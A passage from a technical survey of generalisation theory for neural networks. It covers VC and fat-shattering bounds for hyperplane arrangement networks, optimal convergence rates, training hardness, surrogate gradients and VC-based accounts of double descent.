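| 8 | 70 | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 4.7 × 10¹¹ | 6.9 |
| 46 | 450 | 9.0 × 10¹⁹ | 8.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.97 |
| 519 | 5,180 | 3.8 × 10³² | 3.8 × 10³⁰ | 0.01 |

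The ratio rises at first and falls below 1 again only at about 10²⁰ examples. For large m, the number of cells is close to k^d/d!, which for ten features is about 2,756·m^(5/6), so the ratio is about 2,756/m^(1/6). It reaches 0.01 at nearly 4 × 10³² examples, where the explicit limit on the gap is still 47%.

The factor of 2,756 appears because the hyperplanes can tilt. The axis-parallel grid in the proof has only m¹⁰ cubes, but the class also contains arrangements in general position, which have far more cells. Fixing the grid in advance would reduce V to m¹⁰, or 59,049 for m = 3. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all 2^59,049 ways of labelling the cubes would then limit the gap to 14% for a million examples. The bound on the excess error would still be vacuous for L = 1, because the histogram term, 2L√d/m, is 211% with only three slices per axis.

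An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. For d = 784 and a million examples, n^(−1/(d+2)) is 0.98, so the theoretical guarantee is barely better than with one example. Halving every axis once would require 2⁷⁸⁶ examples, or about 4 × 10²³⁶.

If η depends on only r weighted sums of the features, the HANN's linear layer lets the rate depend on r instead of the number of features. For r of at least 2, the same proof gives a rate of n^(−1/(r+2)), a case that Wang and Scott do not work out. The number of features still affects the constant, because training has to find the right weighted sums. With 784 features, r = 2, 62 hyperplanes and a million examples, the earlier growth-function bound limits the gap to 357%. That bound counts 785 free weights for each hyperplane, but the hyperplanes share a linear layer, so there are only 1,754 free weights in total before the threshold units.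 Counting labellings with the bound for polynomials that Bartlett and colleagues used for ReLU networks lowers the limit to 87%, which is technically not vacuous but is of no practical use.

### Other networks that reach the optimal rate

Most results on optimal rates for neural networks concern regression, where the network estimates a function from noisy values and its error is the mean squared difference from the true function. Charles Stone showed in 1982 that the minimax rate for estimating functions of d variables with smoothness p from n samples is n^(−2p/(2p+d)). Smoothness p = 1 means Lipschitz, and higher values also require smooth derivatives.

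These results also apply to classification. If the labels are coded as 1 and 0, η is the function to estimate, and the classifier predicts +1 wherever the estimate is at least ½. When it doesn't predict the better label at x, the estimate and η(x) are on opposite sides of ½, so the excess error at x, |2η(x) − 1|, is at most twice the estimate's error there. Averaged over x, the excess error is therefore at most twice the square root of the estimate's mean squared error. For p = 1, the mean squared error falls like n^(−2/(d+2)), so the excess classification error falls like n^(−1/(d+2)), the same rate as for HANNs.

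Johannes Schmidt-Hieber proved in 2020 that sparse deep ReLU networks, in which most weights are zero, reach Stone's rate up to logarithmic factors. Wang and Scott describe his networks as having at most of order n log n non-zero weights, but the optimal rate requires fewer. For Lipschitz functions, it requires of order n^(d/(d+2)) non-zero weights, up to a logarithm, which is about one for each cube of the histogram. Yang and Zhou (2023) therefore count this result as underparametrised in *Nonparametric Regression Using Over-parameterized Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*.

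Schmidt-Hieber's theorem has an advantage over the HANN result in high dimensions because it also covers functions built in stages from simpler ones, as Kohler (2025) explains in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network*. If each stage combines at most K quantities, K replaces d in the exponent. For a Lipschitz function of 784 pixels that combines two quantities at a time, the squared error would be of order n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors.

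Yang and Zhou limit the size of the weights instead of their number. They study ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For each hidden unit, they multiply the magnitude of the outgoing weight by the length of the incoming weight vector, and they bound the sum of these products. For Lipschitz functions, the bound has to grow like n^((d+1)/(2d+4)). The network needs at least on the order of n^(d/(d+2)) hidden units, but it can have any larger number, even infinitely many. The function with the lowest squared training error under the weight bound reaches Stone's rate up to a logarithmic factor. Their 2023 paper *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLUᵏ neural networks* had come close to the optimal rate but left open whether overparametrised networks could attain it. The newer proof also works with a penalty on the sum of squared weights, which is common in practice.

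The VC dimension cannot explain Yang and Zhou's result. Shrinking all outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the sign of the output unchanged at every input, so networks with tiny weights can produce every labelling that networks with large weights can. Networks with tiny weights can therefore still shatter sets of every size if their width is unlimited. A sublinear V is one way to reach the optimal rate, but it is not necessary.

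### Minimisers that generalise badly

Wang and Scott's theorem covers every empirical risk minimiser in the class. This matters because an overparametrised network usually has many minimisers, and some of them can generalise very badly.

Kohler and Krzyżak (2019), in *Over-parametrized deep neural networks do not generalize well*, prove that any estimate with close to the lowest possible squared training error has an expected squared error of at least about 1/5 on some data distribution, however large the sample size n is. This distribution has inputs in the unit cube, labels of ±1 and a true regression function of zero. Kohler and Krzyżak also show that gradient descent can produce such an estimate. Their network is extremely large, with n³⁷ small subnetworks in the smallest version for inputs with one feature.

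The lower bound relies on inputs that take only finitely many values. Suppose the input is equally likely to be any of n points, where n is also the number of training examples. About 37% of the points then appear exactly once in the training set. At each of these, a network that fits the data perfectly outputs the single training label, +1 or −1, although the true average is 0. These points alone contribute a squared error of about 0.37. Classifiers that interpolate the data have the same problem. If η is 0.75 everywhere, they have the wrong label at a quarter of these points, which adds at least 4.6 percentage points of excess error for every large n.

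A HANN with a sublinear V can produce too few labellings to interpolate data with noisy labels, so even the minimiser makes training errors. Its guarantee can therefore hold for every distribution of inputs, including Kohler and Krzyżak's. For the same reason, the theorem does not explain why networks that do interpolate noisy data sometimes predict well.

Kohler and Krzyżak point out that their result does not contradict that of Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov, who found interpolating methods with optimal rates for inputs whose density is bounded away from zero and infinity. Under that assumption, a new input almost never coincides with a training input.

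Lin, Wang and Zhou (2021), in *Generalization Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization on Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Nets*, show that the same network can have both good and bad minimisers. If the first hidden layer has at least n units and the network is deep enough, it can add a narrow spike at each training input. Adding these spikes to a good small network makes it fit the data perfectly while hardly changing it elsewhere. If the inputs are not too concentrated (uniform inputs, for example), the result interpolates noisy data and still has a nearly optimal rate. Adding spikes to the zero function fits the data equally well, but the result has no predictive value. A guarantee for ReLU networks of this kind therefore depends on which minimiser training finds, whereas a HANN's small V gives a guarantee that holds for any of them.

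### Results for gradient descent

The theorem for HANNs assumes the minimiser has been found, and Wang and Scott acknowledge that finding it is intractable in practice. Kohler's 2025 paper analyses the training procedure. His network adds up the outputs of many small networks, uses a smooth S-shaped activation function, and has far more weights than examples. With a suitable random start, step size and number of steps, gradient descent reaches a squared error of order n^(−2p/(2p+d)+ε) for any ε > 0 and any p of at least ½. The weights stay bounded during training, which keeps the network within a limited set of functions. Kohler notes that training only the last layer would give the same rate, so the theorem shows no benefit from training the earlier layers.

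*Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer, 2026) extends this to training examples that depend on one another, as successive measurements often do, provided the dependence decays exponentially over time. It also proves that if the inputs lie on a d*-dimensional surface, d* replaces d in the exponent. That assumption suits images, because their pixels do not vary independently.

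The table compares the results for Lipschitz functions. Rates for squared error become the corresponding classification rates when one takes the square root.

| Result | What keeps the network in check | Which trained networks it covers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Scott | few cells | every empirical risk minimiser | excess error n^(−1/(d+2)) |
| Schmidt-Hieber | few non-zero weights | minimisers among sparse networks | squared error n^(−2/(d+2)), up to logarithms |
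| Yang and Zhou | small weights | minimisers under the weight constraint | squared error n^(−2/(d+2)), up to a logarithm |
| Lin and colleagues | nothing | some interpolating minimisers | squared error n^(−2/(d+2)), up to a logarithm |
| Kohler | weights that stay bounded in training | networks from gradient descent | squared error n^(−2/(d+2)+ε) |
| Kohler and colleagues | weights that stay bounded in training | networks from gradient descent, inputs on a surface | squared error n^(−2/(d*+2)+ε) |

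HANNs can also benefit when the inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface, at least if the surface is flat. The k hyperplanes cut a flat d*-dimensional surface into at most C(k,≤d*) cells, regardless of the number of features. If d* ≥ 2 and k grows like n^(1/(d*+2)), the histogram argument gives an excess error of order n^(−1/(d*+2)). The bound on the number of cells fails for curved surfaces, because a single hyperplane can cross a curved surface many times and cut it into many pieces.

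## Training hyperplane arrangement networks in practice

Wang and Scott's optimal rate applies to the empirical risk minimiser, which ordinary training may not find. If training stops at a HANN whose training error is τ above the minimum, the bound on excess error rises by only τ. The bound on the generalisation gap does not change, because it covers every function in the class. The usefulness of these bounds in practice therefore depends on how close training gets to the minimum and whether V is small enough in networks that are large enough to be accurate.

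### Surrogate gradients

Gradient descent changes each weight according to the derivative of the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. A threshold unit outputs +1 whether its weighted sum is 0.2 or 0.3, so a small enough change in its weights has no effect unless an example lies exactly on its hyperplane. The derivative with respect to those weights is therefore zero almost everywhere. Gradient descent could still train the later layers of a HANN to label the cells, but it would not move the hyperplanes.

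The usual remedy is to keep the threshold when computing the output but use a different derivative, called a surrogate, when computing the gradient. The best-known surrogate is the straight-through estimator. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) uses a form that passes the gradient on unchanged if the weighted sum z is between −1 and 1, and blocks it otherwise. Suppose z is 0.3 and the loss would fall if the unit's output were lower. The estimator lowers z as though z were the output, and after enough steps z becomes negative and the output flips to −1.

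SwishSign, which Sajad Darabi and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the slope of a steep S-shaped curve. In Larq, the software library that Wang and Scott used, this slope is

β · (2 − βz·tanh(βz/2)) / (1 + cosh(βz)),

with β = 5 by default.

| Weighted sum z | True derivative | Straight-through | SwishSign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | about 0 |

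SwishSign thus concentrates the updates on examples close to the hyperplane.

*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) interprets surrogates as approximations to the true gradient of a noisy network. Adding random noise to z makes the unit's average output vary smoothly with the weights, so it has a useful derivative. Noise distributed uniformly between −1 and 1 gives exactly the straight-through rule above. SwishSign does not correspond exactly to any noise distribution, because its slope is negative in places and a probability density cannot be negative.

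### What theory guarantees about surrogate training

Theorems about surrogate training cover much simpler settings than a HANN. In *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, Ying (2026) analyses a layer of threshold units whose outgoing weights are fixed and whose incoming weights all start at zero, trained with a version of the estimator that never blocks the gradient. Ying shows that the weight vectors of all units remain multiples of a single vector throughout training. The layer's hyperplanes therefore coincide, and the network is a linear classifier with a boundary through the origin, however wide the layer is.

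One pass through n training examples produces a sequence of networks. If some such boundary separates the classes with every input at least γ away from it, and no input is further than R from the origin, a network picked at random from this sequence has an expected error of at most R²/(γ²n). For R = 1, γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, this bound is 1%.

Ying also proves a bound of order 1/√n that does not require separable classes, but it applies to a substitute loss, max(0, −y·(u·x)) for an input x with label y. This loss is already zero at the starting point u = 0, so a low value does not imply few mistakes.

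*Beyond Discreteness* (2025) studies two-layer networks in which each weight and activation takes one of two values. For Gaussian inputs with d features, on the order of d² examples are enough for the weights averaged over training to converge to the optimum, and on the order of d⁴ are enough for the final weights to converge. With noisy labels, the weights repeatedly reach the optimum and leave it. In experiments with some other input distributions, the weights did not converge.

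A HANN starts from random weights and has trainable layers after the threshold units, so neither result applies to it.

### The hardness of finding the minimiser

A HANN with k = 2 can fit the training set perfectly if and only if two hyperplanes can divide the space so that no cell contains examples with different labels. Deciding whether this is possible is a known geometric problem called 2-Hyperplane Separability, which Froese and Hertrich (2023) use in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* to prove hardness results for neural networks. Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logical satisfiability problems, the exponent of n in the running time of any algorithm for this problem must grow in proportion to the number of features d.

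With many hyperplanes, two features are enough to make the problem hard. Megiddo proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether k lines can separate two sets of points in the plane in this sense, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. Froese and Hertrich prove a similar result for networks that output a weighted sum of k threshold units. Because these results concern zero training error, they also rule out efficient algorithms that always come within a constant factor of the minimum error. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (Boob, 2018) recounts an earlier hardness proof for a network of three threshold units.

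For fixed k and d, a polynomial-time algorithm can list every way in which k hyperplanes can divide the training examples, give each cell its majority label and keep the best result. *Neural networks with linear threshold activations* (Khalife, Cheng and Basu, 2021) gives an exact algorithm for threshold networks with any fixed architecture. Such methods quickly become impractical. A single line can divide a million points in the plane in about 5 × 10¹¹ ways, and there are roughly 10⁶⁴⁰ ways to choose 62 of these divisions.

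*Globally Optimal Training of Neural Networks with Threshold Activation Functions* (2023) instead adds a penalty on large weights and converts training into an equivalent convex problem that standard solvers can handle. This requires the last hidden layer to be wide enough, but the threshold layer in a HANN has to stay narrow to keep V small.

Training ReLU networks can remain hard even when the weights, biases and data all come from a small set of integers. Ganian, Sommer and Sorge (2026) show in *Tractability via Low Dimensionality* that training is NP-hard for a single output unit with no hidden layer, even if the only values are 0 and 1. It is also NP-hard with two inputs, one hidden layer and three training examples, if there are many outputs. Training becomes tractable when the number of inputs, the width and the number of outputs are all small, partly because a few inputs with a few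 possible values allow only a few distinct examples. That reasoning does not apply to HANNs, whose inputs and weights are real numbers.

These hardness results all concern the worst case, and their proofs use training sets built to encode logical or combinatorial puzzles, so they do not show that training fails on ordinary data. They do rule out a general, efficient way to check how far a trained HANN is from the minimum.

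### Two moons

Wang and Scott's first experiment, from 2021, used the two-moons data, a synthetic set of points that form two interlocking crescents in the plane, one for each label. Their HANN had ten lines, which can create at most 56 cells, followed by 1,024 (2¹⁰) ReLU units, enough for the later layers to compute every Boolean function of the ten signs. Over ten runs with new data and new starting weights, SwishSign reliably gave higher validation accuracy than the straight-through estimator, so Wang and Scott used it from then on.

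Some cells contained no training examples. Their labels did not affect the training loss, but in repeated runs the network labelled them in ways that kept the decision boundary simple. The VC bound cannot explain this, because it treats all labellings of the cells alike. This probably happens partly because two neighbouring cells usually differ in only one of the ten signs, so the later layers receive similar inputs for both.

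With ten lines, the growth-function bound on the generalisation gap falls below 100% only once there are about 10,200 training examples. The whole network has about 12,300 weights, so it is overparametrised with a non-vacuous bound only in the narrow range between about 10,200 and 12,300 examples.

### The 121 UCI datasets

The main experiment used a collection of 121 classification problems that Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues assembled in *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?* (2014), mostly from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). The problems have 10 to 130,064 examples, 3 to 262 features and 2 to 100 classes.

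Wang and Scott trained HANNs with k = 15 (HANN15) and k = 100 (HANN100) and compared them with two kinds of network that have no threshold layer. Self-normalising networks, from *Self-Normalizing Neural Networks* (Klambauer, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2017), use an activation function that keeps the mean and variance of signals stable from layer to layer. Dendritic networks have units modelled on the branched inputs of nerve cells.

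Wang and Scott report that the median accuracy of HANN15 was within 1.5 percentage points of the two methods it was compared with, and that HANN100 eliminated the difference. The counts below, based on their accuracy table, show how often each network did better on 119 of the datasets.

| Comparison | HANN better | Equal | HANN worse | Median difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANN15 and self-normalising | 34 | 15 | 70 | −1.0 |
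| HANN15 and dendritic | 34 | 11 | 74 | −1.4 |
| HANN100 and self-normalising | 53 | 13 | 53 | 0 |
| HANN100 and dendritic | 37 | 25 | 57 | 0 |

HANN100 is evenly matched with self-normalising networks. It loses to dendritic networks more often than it beats them, and the median difference is zero only because they tie so often. Many of the test sets are tiny, so small differences on single datasets mean little. Some large differences also mean little. On one set of heart scans, both HANNs beat the self-normalising network by 42 points, but a classifier that always gave the more common label would match their 92% accuracy.

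HANN15 did worst on problems with many classes. On a chess endgame dataset with 18 classes, it was right 48% of the time, compared with 73% for HANN100 and 88% for the self-normalising network.

Wang and Scott call these results state of the art, which is true at most among neural networks. Klambauer and colleagues found that random forests and support vector machines, two older methods, did better than self-normalising networks on the 75 datasets with fewer than 1,000 examples.

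The self-normalising networks had at least 500,000 weights on average and the dendritic ones at least 250,000, compared with about 100,000 for HANN100 and 10,000 for HANN15. The largest training set, from the particle-physics dataset MiniBooNE, has 77,904 examples with 50 features each. Wang and Scott conclude that all the networks are overparametrised for the collection. However, the layer sizes in their appendix give HANN15 about 18,800 weights on MiniBooNE, so it is not overparametrised there.

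### Does the guarantee cover these runs?

The theory for two labels applies directly to only 55 of the 121 datasets. The number of cells is a more serious problem. When a dataset had more than 50 features and more than 50 examples, Wang and Scott first used principal component analysis to reduce the features to 50 weighted sums, which amounts to a fixed linear layer with r = 50. Otherwise r was the number of features. For 63 of the datasets, r was at least 15, so 15 hyperplanes could create all 2¹⁵ = 32,768 cells. Only three of those datasets have more than 32,768 examples, even counting the test examples.

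The remaining datasets have fewer possible cells, but still too many for the explicit bound to fall below 100%. That would take at least 22 examples per possible cell, and none of the 121 datasets has even four. For HANN15 on MiniBooNE, the bound on the gap is 346%. Fixing the label of every cell in advance would lower it only to 162%, because 15 hyperplanes in 50 dimensions can still be positioned in so many ways.

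If the later layers can compute every Boolean function, the guarantee fails for k = 100 for any choice of constants. Even with three features, the fewest in the collection, 100 planes can create 166,751 cells. V is at least the number of cells, so it exceeds the number of examples in every dataset.

The later layers in these experiments contained only one hidden layer, with 1,000 ReLU units. For 100 signs, such a network can compute only a minute fraction of all Boolean functions. For 15 signs, the standard construction for computing all of them uses 32,768 units, but it is not known to be the smallest possible, and simple counting does not rule out that 1,000 are enough. The upper bound on V holds either way, but the lower bound of one point per cell may not. The true V of the trained networks could therefore be smaller than these figures suggest, but Wang and Scott give no better bound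 for them.

The training procedure also departed from the theorem. Wang and Scott fixed k at 15 or 100 rather than choosing it based on the sample size, and used validation accuracy to choose which version of each network to keep. They also applied dropout, which randomly sets some of the threshold units' outputs to zero during training. According to their appendix, this improved generalisation by preventing the training accuracy from reaching 100%, so they deliberately avoided the minimiser that the theorem is about. If V had been small relative to n, the gap between training and test accuracy would have been small with or without dropout.

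The experiments therefore show that using one layer of threshold units need not reduce accuracy much on this kind of data, at least with 100 hyperplanes. They do not test the guarantee or the optimal rate. A suitable test, which would be easy to run, is to train a HANN with 14 lines in the plane and 2¹⁴ hidden ReLU units on 200,000 examples. This network can give its cells any labels, and it has about 262,000 weights, so it would be overparametrised. The explicit limit on its generalisation gap would be 31%.

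## Bounding the VC dimension by the size of the weights

A HANN's VC dimension is small if its threshold layer can pass on only a limited number of signals. Limiting the size of the weights gives another guarantee that does not depend on their number. This suits ordinary networks better, because common training methods tend to keep weights small. However, it needs a stricter definition of shattering, because the ordinary VC dimension does not depend on how confidently a network labels a point.

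### Hyperplanes with a margin

A hyperplane classifier with N features labels an input x with the sign of w·x + b. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes no labels, so we can scale them until w·x + b is +1 or −1 at the training example nearest the boundary. The distance from the boundary to that example, called the margin, is then 1/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so smaller weights mean a wider margin.

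Vapnik's bound for inputs in a ball of radius 1 is

V ≤ min(‖w‖², N) + 1.

If the inputs lie in a ball of radius R, the bound uses R²‖w‖² in place of ‖w‖². With a margin of 0.25 in the unit ball, ‖w‖² is 16, so the VC dimension V is at most 17, even with a million features.

The bound applies to a class whose rules may leave points unlabelled, which *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026) calls a partial class. The class has one rule for every b and every w with ‖w‖ ≤ A, where A is fixed before seeing the data. The rule outputs +1 where w·x + b ≥ 1, −1 where w·x + b ≤ −1, and no label in the strip between. The class shatters a set only if, for every labelling, some rule gives all the points their desired labels, with none in its strip. Without the strip, the limit on ‖w‖ would have no effect, because shrinking w and b by the same factor preserves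 every sign, so V would be N + 1 however small A was.

The proof bounds the length of a sum from below and above. Suppose the class shatters m points in the unit ball, where m is even, and take any labelling y with equally many +1s and −1s. Some rule in the class satisfies yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 at every point. Adding these m inequalities cancels b and gives w·(Σ yᵢxᵢ) ≥ m. Since ‖w‖ ≤ A, the vector Σ yᵢxᵢ has length at least m/A. The signs also make the terms partly cancel, so the squared length, averaged over all balanced labellings, is at most m²/(m − 1). Therefore m²/A² ≤ m²/(m − 1), which gives m ≤ A² + 1.

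(For odd m, A² has to be rounded up. The corners of an equilateral triangle on the unit circle show why. Rules with ‖w‖² ≤ 16/9 shatter them, although 16/9 + 1 is less than 3.)

The bound is almost exact when there are enough features. Inputs with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere lie in the unit ball, and weights with ‖w‖² = m can shatter m different inputs of this kind. Any labeling can be produced by setting the weight on each input's nonzero feature to that input's label, ±1, and all other weights to 0.

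### The fat-shattering dimension

The fat-shattering dimension extends this idea to any class of real-valued functions, such as the functions a neural network computes before we take the sign of its output. A class γ-shatters a set of points if we can assign each point a fixed level such that, for every labelling, some function in the class is at least γ above the point's level at every point labelled +1 and at least γ below it at every point labelled −1. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ, written fat(γ), is the size of the largest set that the class γ-shatters.

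For the linear functions w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ A on the unit ball, nearly the same proof shows that fat(γ) is at most A²/γ², regardless of the number of features. The fat-shattering dimension can also be finite when V is infinite. Two-layer networks of unlimited width with a limit on the size of their weights, such as those of Yang and Zhou, are an example.

A finite fat-shattering dimension gives uniform convergence, but only down to a certain accuracy. Alon and colleagues bound the number of examples needed for functions with values between −1 and 1. Their γ is the full distance between the high and low values, which is twice the γ above. If D is the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ, then on the order of (D + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough, and for some classes necessary, to estimate the averages of all functions in the class to within γ + ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

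Earlier theorems were suboptimal in either the scale or the number of examples. According to *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (2026), the first general theorem guaranteed an accuracy of only cγ, with c at least 10. That paper reached the optimal scale in May 2026, but with extra logarithmic factors. For linear functions the dimension is proportional to 1/γ², so a scale ten times finer makes it a hundred times larger. The October theorem fixes both problems but does not specify the constant, so it does not give a numerical guarantee for a trained network.

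### Bartlett's bounds for networks of any width

Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, used the fat-shattering dimension to explain why networks often predicted well with far fewer examples than weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has a true error of at most

(share of training examples that are wrong or have an output smaller than γ in magnitude) + √( (2/n) · (D·ln(50en/D)·log₂(1250n) + ln(4/δ)) ),

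where D is now fat(γ/16). The first term counts a correct but hesitant answer as a mistake. Training usually makes such answers rare, because it pushes outputs towards +1 or −1. If the mean squared error on the training set is 0.01, for example, at most 4% of the outputs can have the wrong sign or a magnitude below 0.5.

Bartlett then bounded D for networks of sigmoid units. If a two-layer network has d inputs and the magnitudes of its output unit's weights sum to at most A, its fat-shattering dimension is at most of order A²d/γ², up to logarithmic factors, for any number of hidden units.

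The bound doesn't depend on the network's width because a few hidden units can approximate the combined output of many. Suppose each hidden unit outputs a number between −1 and 1, and let A bound the sum of the magnitudes of the outgoing weights. If we draw k hidden units at random, with probabilities proportional to those magnitudes, and average their suitably signed and scaled outputs, the result differs from the full network's weighted sum by at most about A/√k. If A is 10, then 400 units approximate the sum to within about 0.5, even if the network has a million units.

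With more layers, the limit on weight size matters far more. If all incoming weights of each unit have magnitudes that sum to at most A, and the inputs are at most B in magnitude, the bound for ℓ layers is of order

B² · (cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)) · log d / γ^(2ℓ),

again up to logarithmic factors. For A = 2, and ignoring the constant c, the power of A is 64 for two layers and about a billion for five.

The constants are also large. For linear functions with ‖w‖² ≤ 4 on the unit ball and γ = 1, D could be as high as 1,024. At 95% confidence, the square-root term is then 306% for 50,000 examples and 85% for a million. Bartlett's theorem showed that a bound can depend on the size of the weights instead of their number, but it did not give a useful guarantee for typical networks of the time.

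Later proofs give much better values by using Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the functions in a class can match random labels on average. They replace the count of mistakes with the ramp loss, which is 1 when the output has the wrong sign and falls steadily to 0 as a correct output grows from 0 to 1 in magnitude. For linear functions w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ A on a ball of radius R, the true error is at most

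(average ramp loss on the training set) + 2AR/√n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The middle term again comes from the length of a randomly signed sum of inputs. In the same case, with 50,000 training examples, the two terms after the ramp loss add up to 2.3% instead of 306%.

### Double descent

Classical statistics predicts a U-shaped curve when test error is plotted against model size, because a small model cannot fit the pattern in the data and a large one also fits the noise. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a different curve, which they called double descent. Test error falls, rises to a peak near the smallest size at which the model can fit the training labels perfectly, and then falls again as the model grows. *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks* recounts that physicists had already found this behaviour in linear classifiers in the 1990s.

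Least squares shows how the peak can arise. Suppose a model predicts n labels using a weighted sum of N features. When N is less than n, the model usually cannot fit every label. When N = n, there is typically exactly one perfect fit, and it may need huge weights to fit the noise. When N exceeds n, there are infinitely many perfect fits, and the standard method, the pseudo-inverse, gives the one with the smallest ‖w‖. Adding a feature cannot raise this minimum, because giving the new feature a weight of zero preserves the previous solution.

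Double descent does not contradict VC bounds, which limit the worst case and do not predict what happens in a typical one, as *Techniques for mitigating overfitting in machine learning* points out. The open question is whether they can explain the second descent. Lee and Cherkassky (2022), in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent*, argue that they can, if one uses weight size to estimate V. (Others, including Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, instead reconsider how to count parameters.)

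### Lee and Cherkassky's experiments

Their main task was to tell handwritten 5s from 8s in MNIST, with 800 training and 2,000 test images. They passed each image through N fixed random features, either ReLU units or waves, and trained only a linear classifier on the outputs. They fitted this classifier either by least squares or as a support vector machine, which is trained to separate the classes by a wide margin. They then estimated V as min(‖w‖², N) + 1, using the trained weights w.

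According to Lee and Cherkassky, the two descents correspond to two ways of lowering the same bound. With few features, N limits V, and adding features reduces training error but raises V. With many features, training error is already zero, and adding more lowers V because ‖w‖ shrinks.

Lee and Cherkassky's curves fit this account in several respects. For least squares, test error peaked at about 800 features, the number of training examples. For the support vector machine, training error reached zero at about 100 features, and the curve for clean labels showed no visible first descent. When they corrupted some labels, ‖w‖ rose and the second descent became flatter, ending above the lowest error of the first.

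The size of the weights also explains why adding training examples sometimes makes predictions worse. If the number of features is fixed at 500, for example, each new example up to the 500th adds a label that the weights have to fit, so the smallest ‖w‖ that fits them all rises. Experiments on four other datasets, including photographs of cats and cars, gave similar results.

### Choosing the class after training

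A VC bound requires a class of functions fixed before seeing the data, but Lee and Cherkassky measure ‖w‖ after training. They address this with structural risk minimisation, Vapnik's method of arranging classes in order of complexity. They group all functions with the same training error and order them by ‖w‖². The ordering meets the requirement because it can be chosen in advance, but the grouping does not fully meet it, because which functions have zero training error depends on the data.

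The standard repair works as follows:

1. Before seeing the data, choose a sequence of classes, for example ‖w‖² ≤ 1, ‖w‖² ≤ 2, ‖w‖² ≤ 4 and so on.
2. Divide the allowed failure probability δ among them, giving the j-th class δ/(j(j+1)). These shares add up to δ.
3. After training, use the bound for the smallest class that contains the trained classifier.

With probability at least 1 − δ all the bounds hold at once, so it does no harm to choose among them afterwards. The cost is small. With 2,000 features, the least-squares classifier had ‖w‖² = 3.3. If its inputs lay in the unit ball, the Rademacher bound for a class with that limit fixed in advance would be 17% at 95% confidence. With the sequence above, the classifier belongs to the third class, ‖w‖² ≤ 4, whose share of δ is one twelfth, and the bound rises to 20%. (The ramp loss is zero here because least squares fits every label exactly.)

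Another problem remains even with structural risk minimisation. Lee and Cherkassky put ‖w‖² into a bound for ordinary classifiers, but ‖w‖² limits V only for the partial class. A new example may fall inside the unlabelled strip, where the trained classifier must still label it. The ordinary class with ‖w‖² ≤ 4 and 2,000 features has V = 2,001, more than twice the number of training examples. A valid argument needs a theorem designed for margins, such as Bartlett's or the Rademacher bound.

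### The radius of the ball

A more serious difficulty is that the data may not lie in the unit ball, as the bound requires. Lee and Cherkassky tried to meet this condition by rescaling every feature to lie between −1 and 1, but a point with 2,000 such features can be up to √2000, or about 45, from the origin. If the features typically had a magnitude of 0.2, R would be about 9. Vapnik's formula would then limit V to about 265 instead of 4.3, and the Rademacher bound would rise from 20% to 133%. The Rademacher bound would stay below 100% only if the typical magnitude were below about 0.15.

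Ignoring R also exaggerates the fall in V as features are added. Suppose we duplicate every feature and split each weight equally between the two copies. The classifier is unchanged, but ‖w‖² halves, and so does the estimate of V. In the correct formula, R² doubles, so R²‖w‖² stays the same. Part of the measured decline in ‖w‖² may therefore come from spreading the same function over more features. This effect cannot explain the peak near 800 features, so the norm still contains information about test error.

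### The constants in the formula

For a classifier with zero training error, the bound that Lee and Cherkassky use is

true error ≤ (a₁/n) · (V·(ln(a₂n/V) + 1) + ln(4/η)),

where η is the probability of failure. They set η to 4/√n, which for 800 examples means a confidence of only 86%. Vapnik's proof gives a₁ = 4 and a₂ = 2. The 2 is there because the proof adds a ghost sample as large as the training set.

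Lee and Cherkassky consider these values too pessimistic for real data. In the September 2022 version of their paper, they use 3 and 1 for the main results and suggest 1 and 1 for clean, well-separated data. The table shows the effect of this choice with 800 examples. The last column uses V = 3.3, the squared norm for 2,000 features, for which the measured test error was 3.7%.

| a₁ and a₂ | Where they come from | Bound for V = 40 | Bound for V = 3.3 |
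|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | suggested for clean data | 20% | 3.1% |
| 3 and 1 | used for the main results | 61% | 9.3% |
| 4 and 2 | Vapnik's proof | 95% | 13.5% |

With constants of 1, the supposed upper bound for V = 3.3 is slightly below the measured error, although including the extra 1 from Vapnik's formula would raise it to 3.8%. Lee and Cherkassky report that these constants give values that are too low when 5% of the labels are wrong. They defend 3 and 1 as practical values that worked on several datasets, and they describe VC bounds as mainly conceptual tools. But once constants are chosen to match test errors, the bound is a fitted curve and no longer a guarantee. The fit may be useful for prediction, but its accuracy is not evidence that the theorem explains the error.

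Better proofs might lower the bound of 95%, but no valid bound for V = 40 and n = 800 can be much below 10%, because a rule can fit the whole sample and still have an error of that size. Suppose there are 380 equally likely points whose true label is always −1, and the class contains the rules that label at most 40 of them +1, so V = 40. A sample of 800 usually misses at least 40 of the points, and a rule that labels 40 missed points +1 then has zero training error and a true error of 10.5%. A bound of 20% may be possible, but nobody has proved it.

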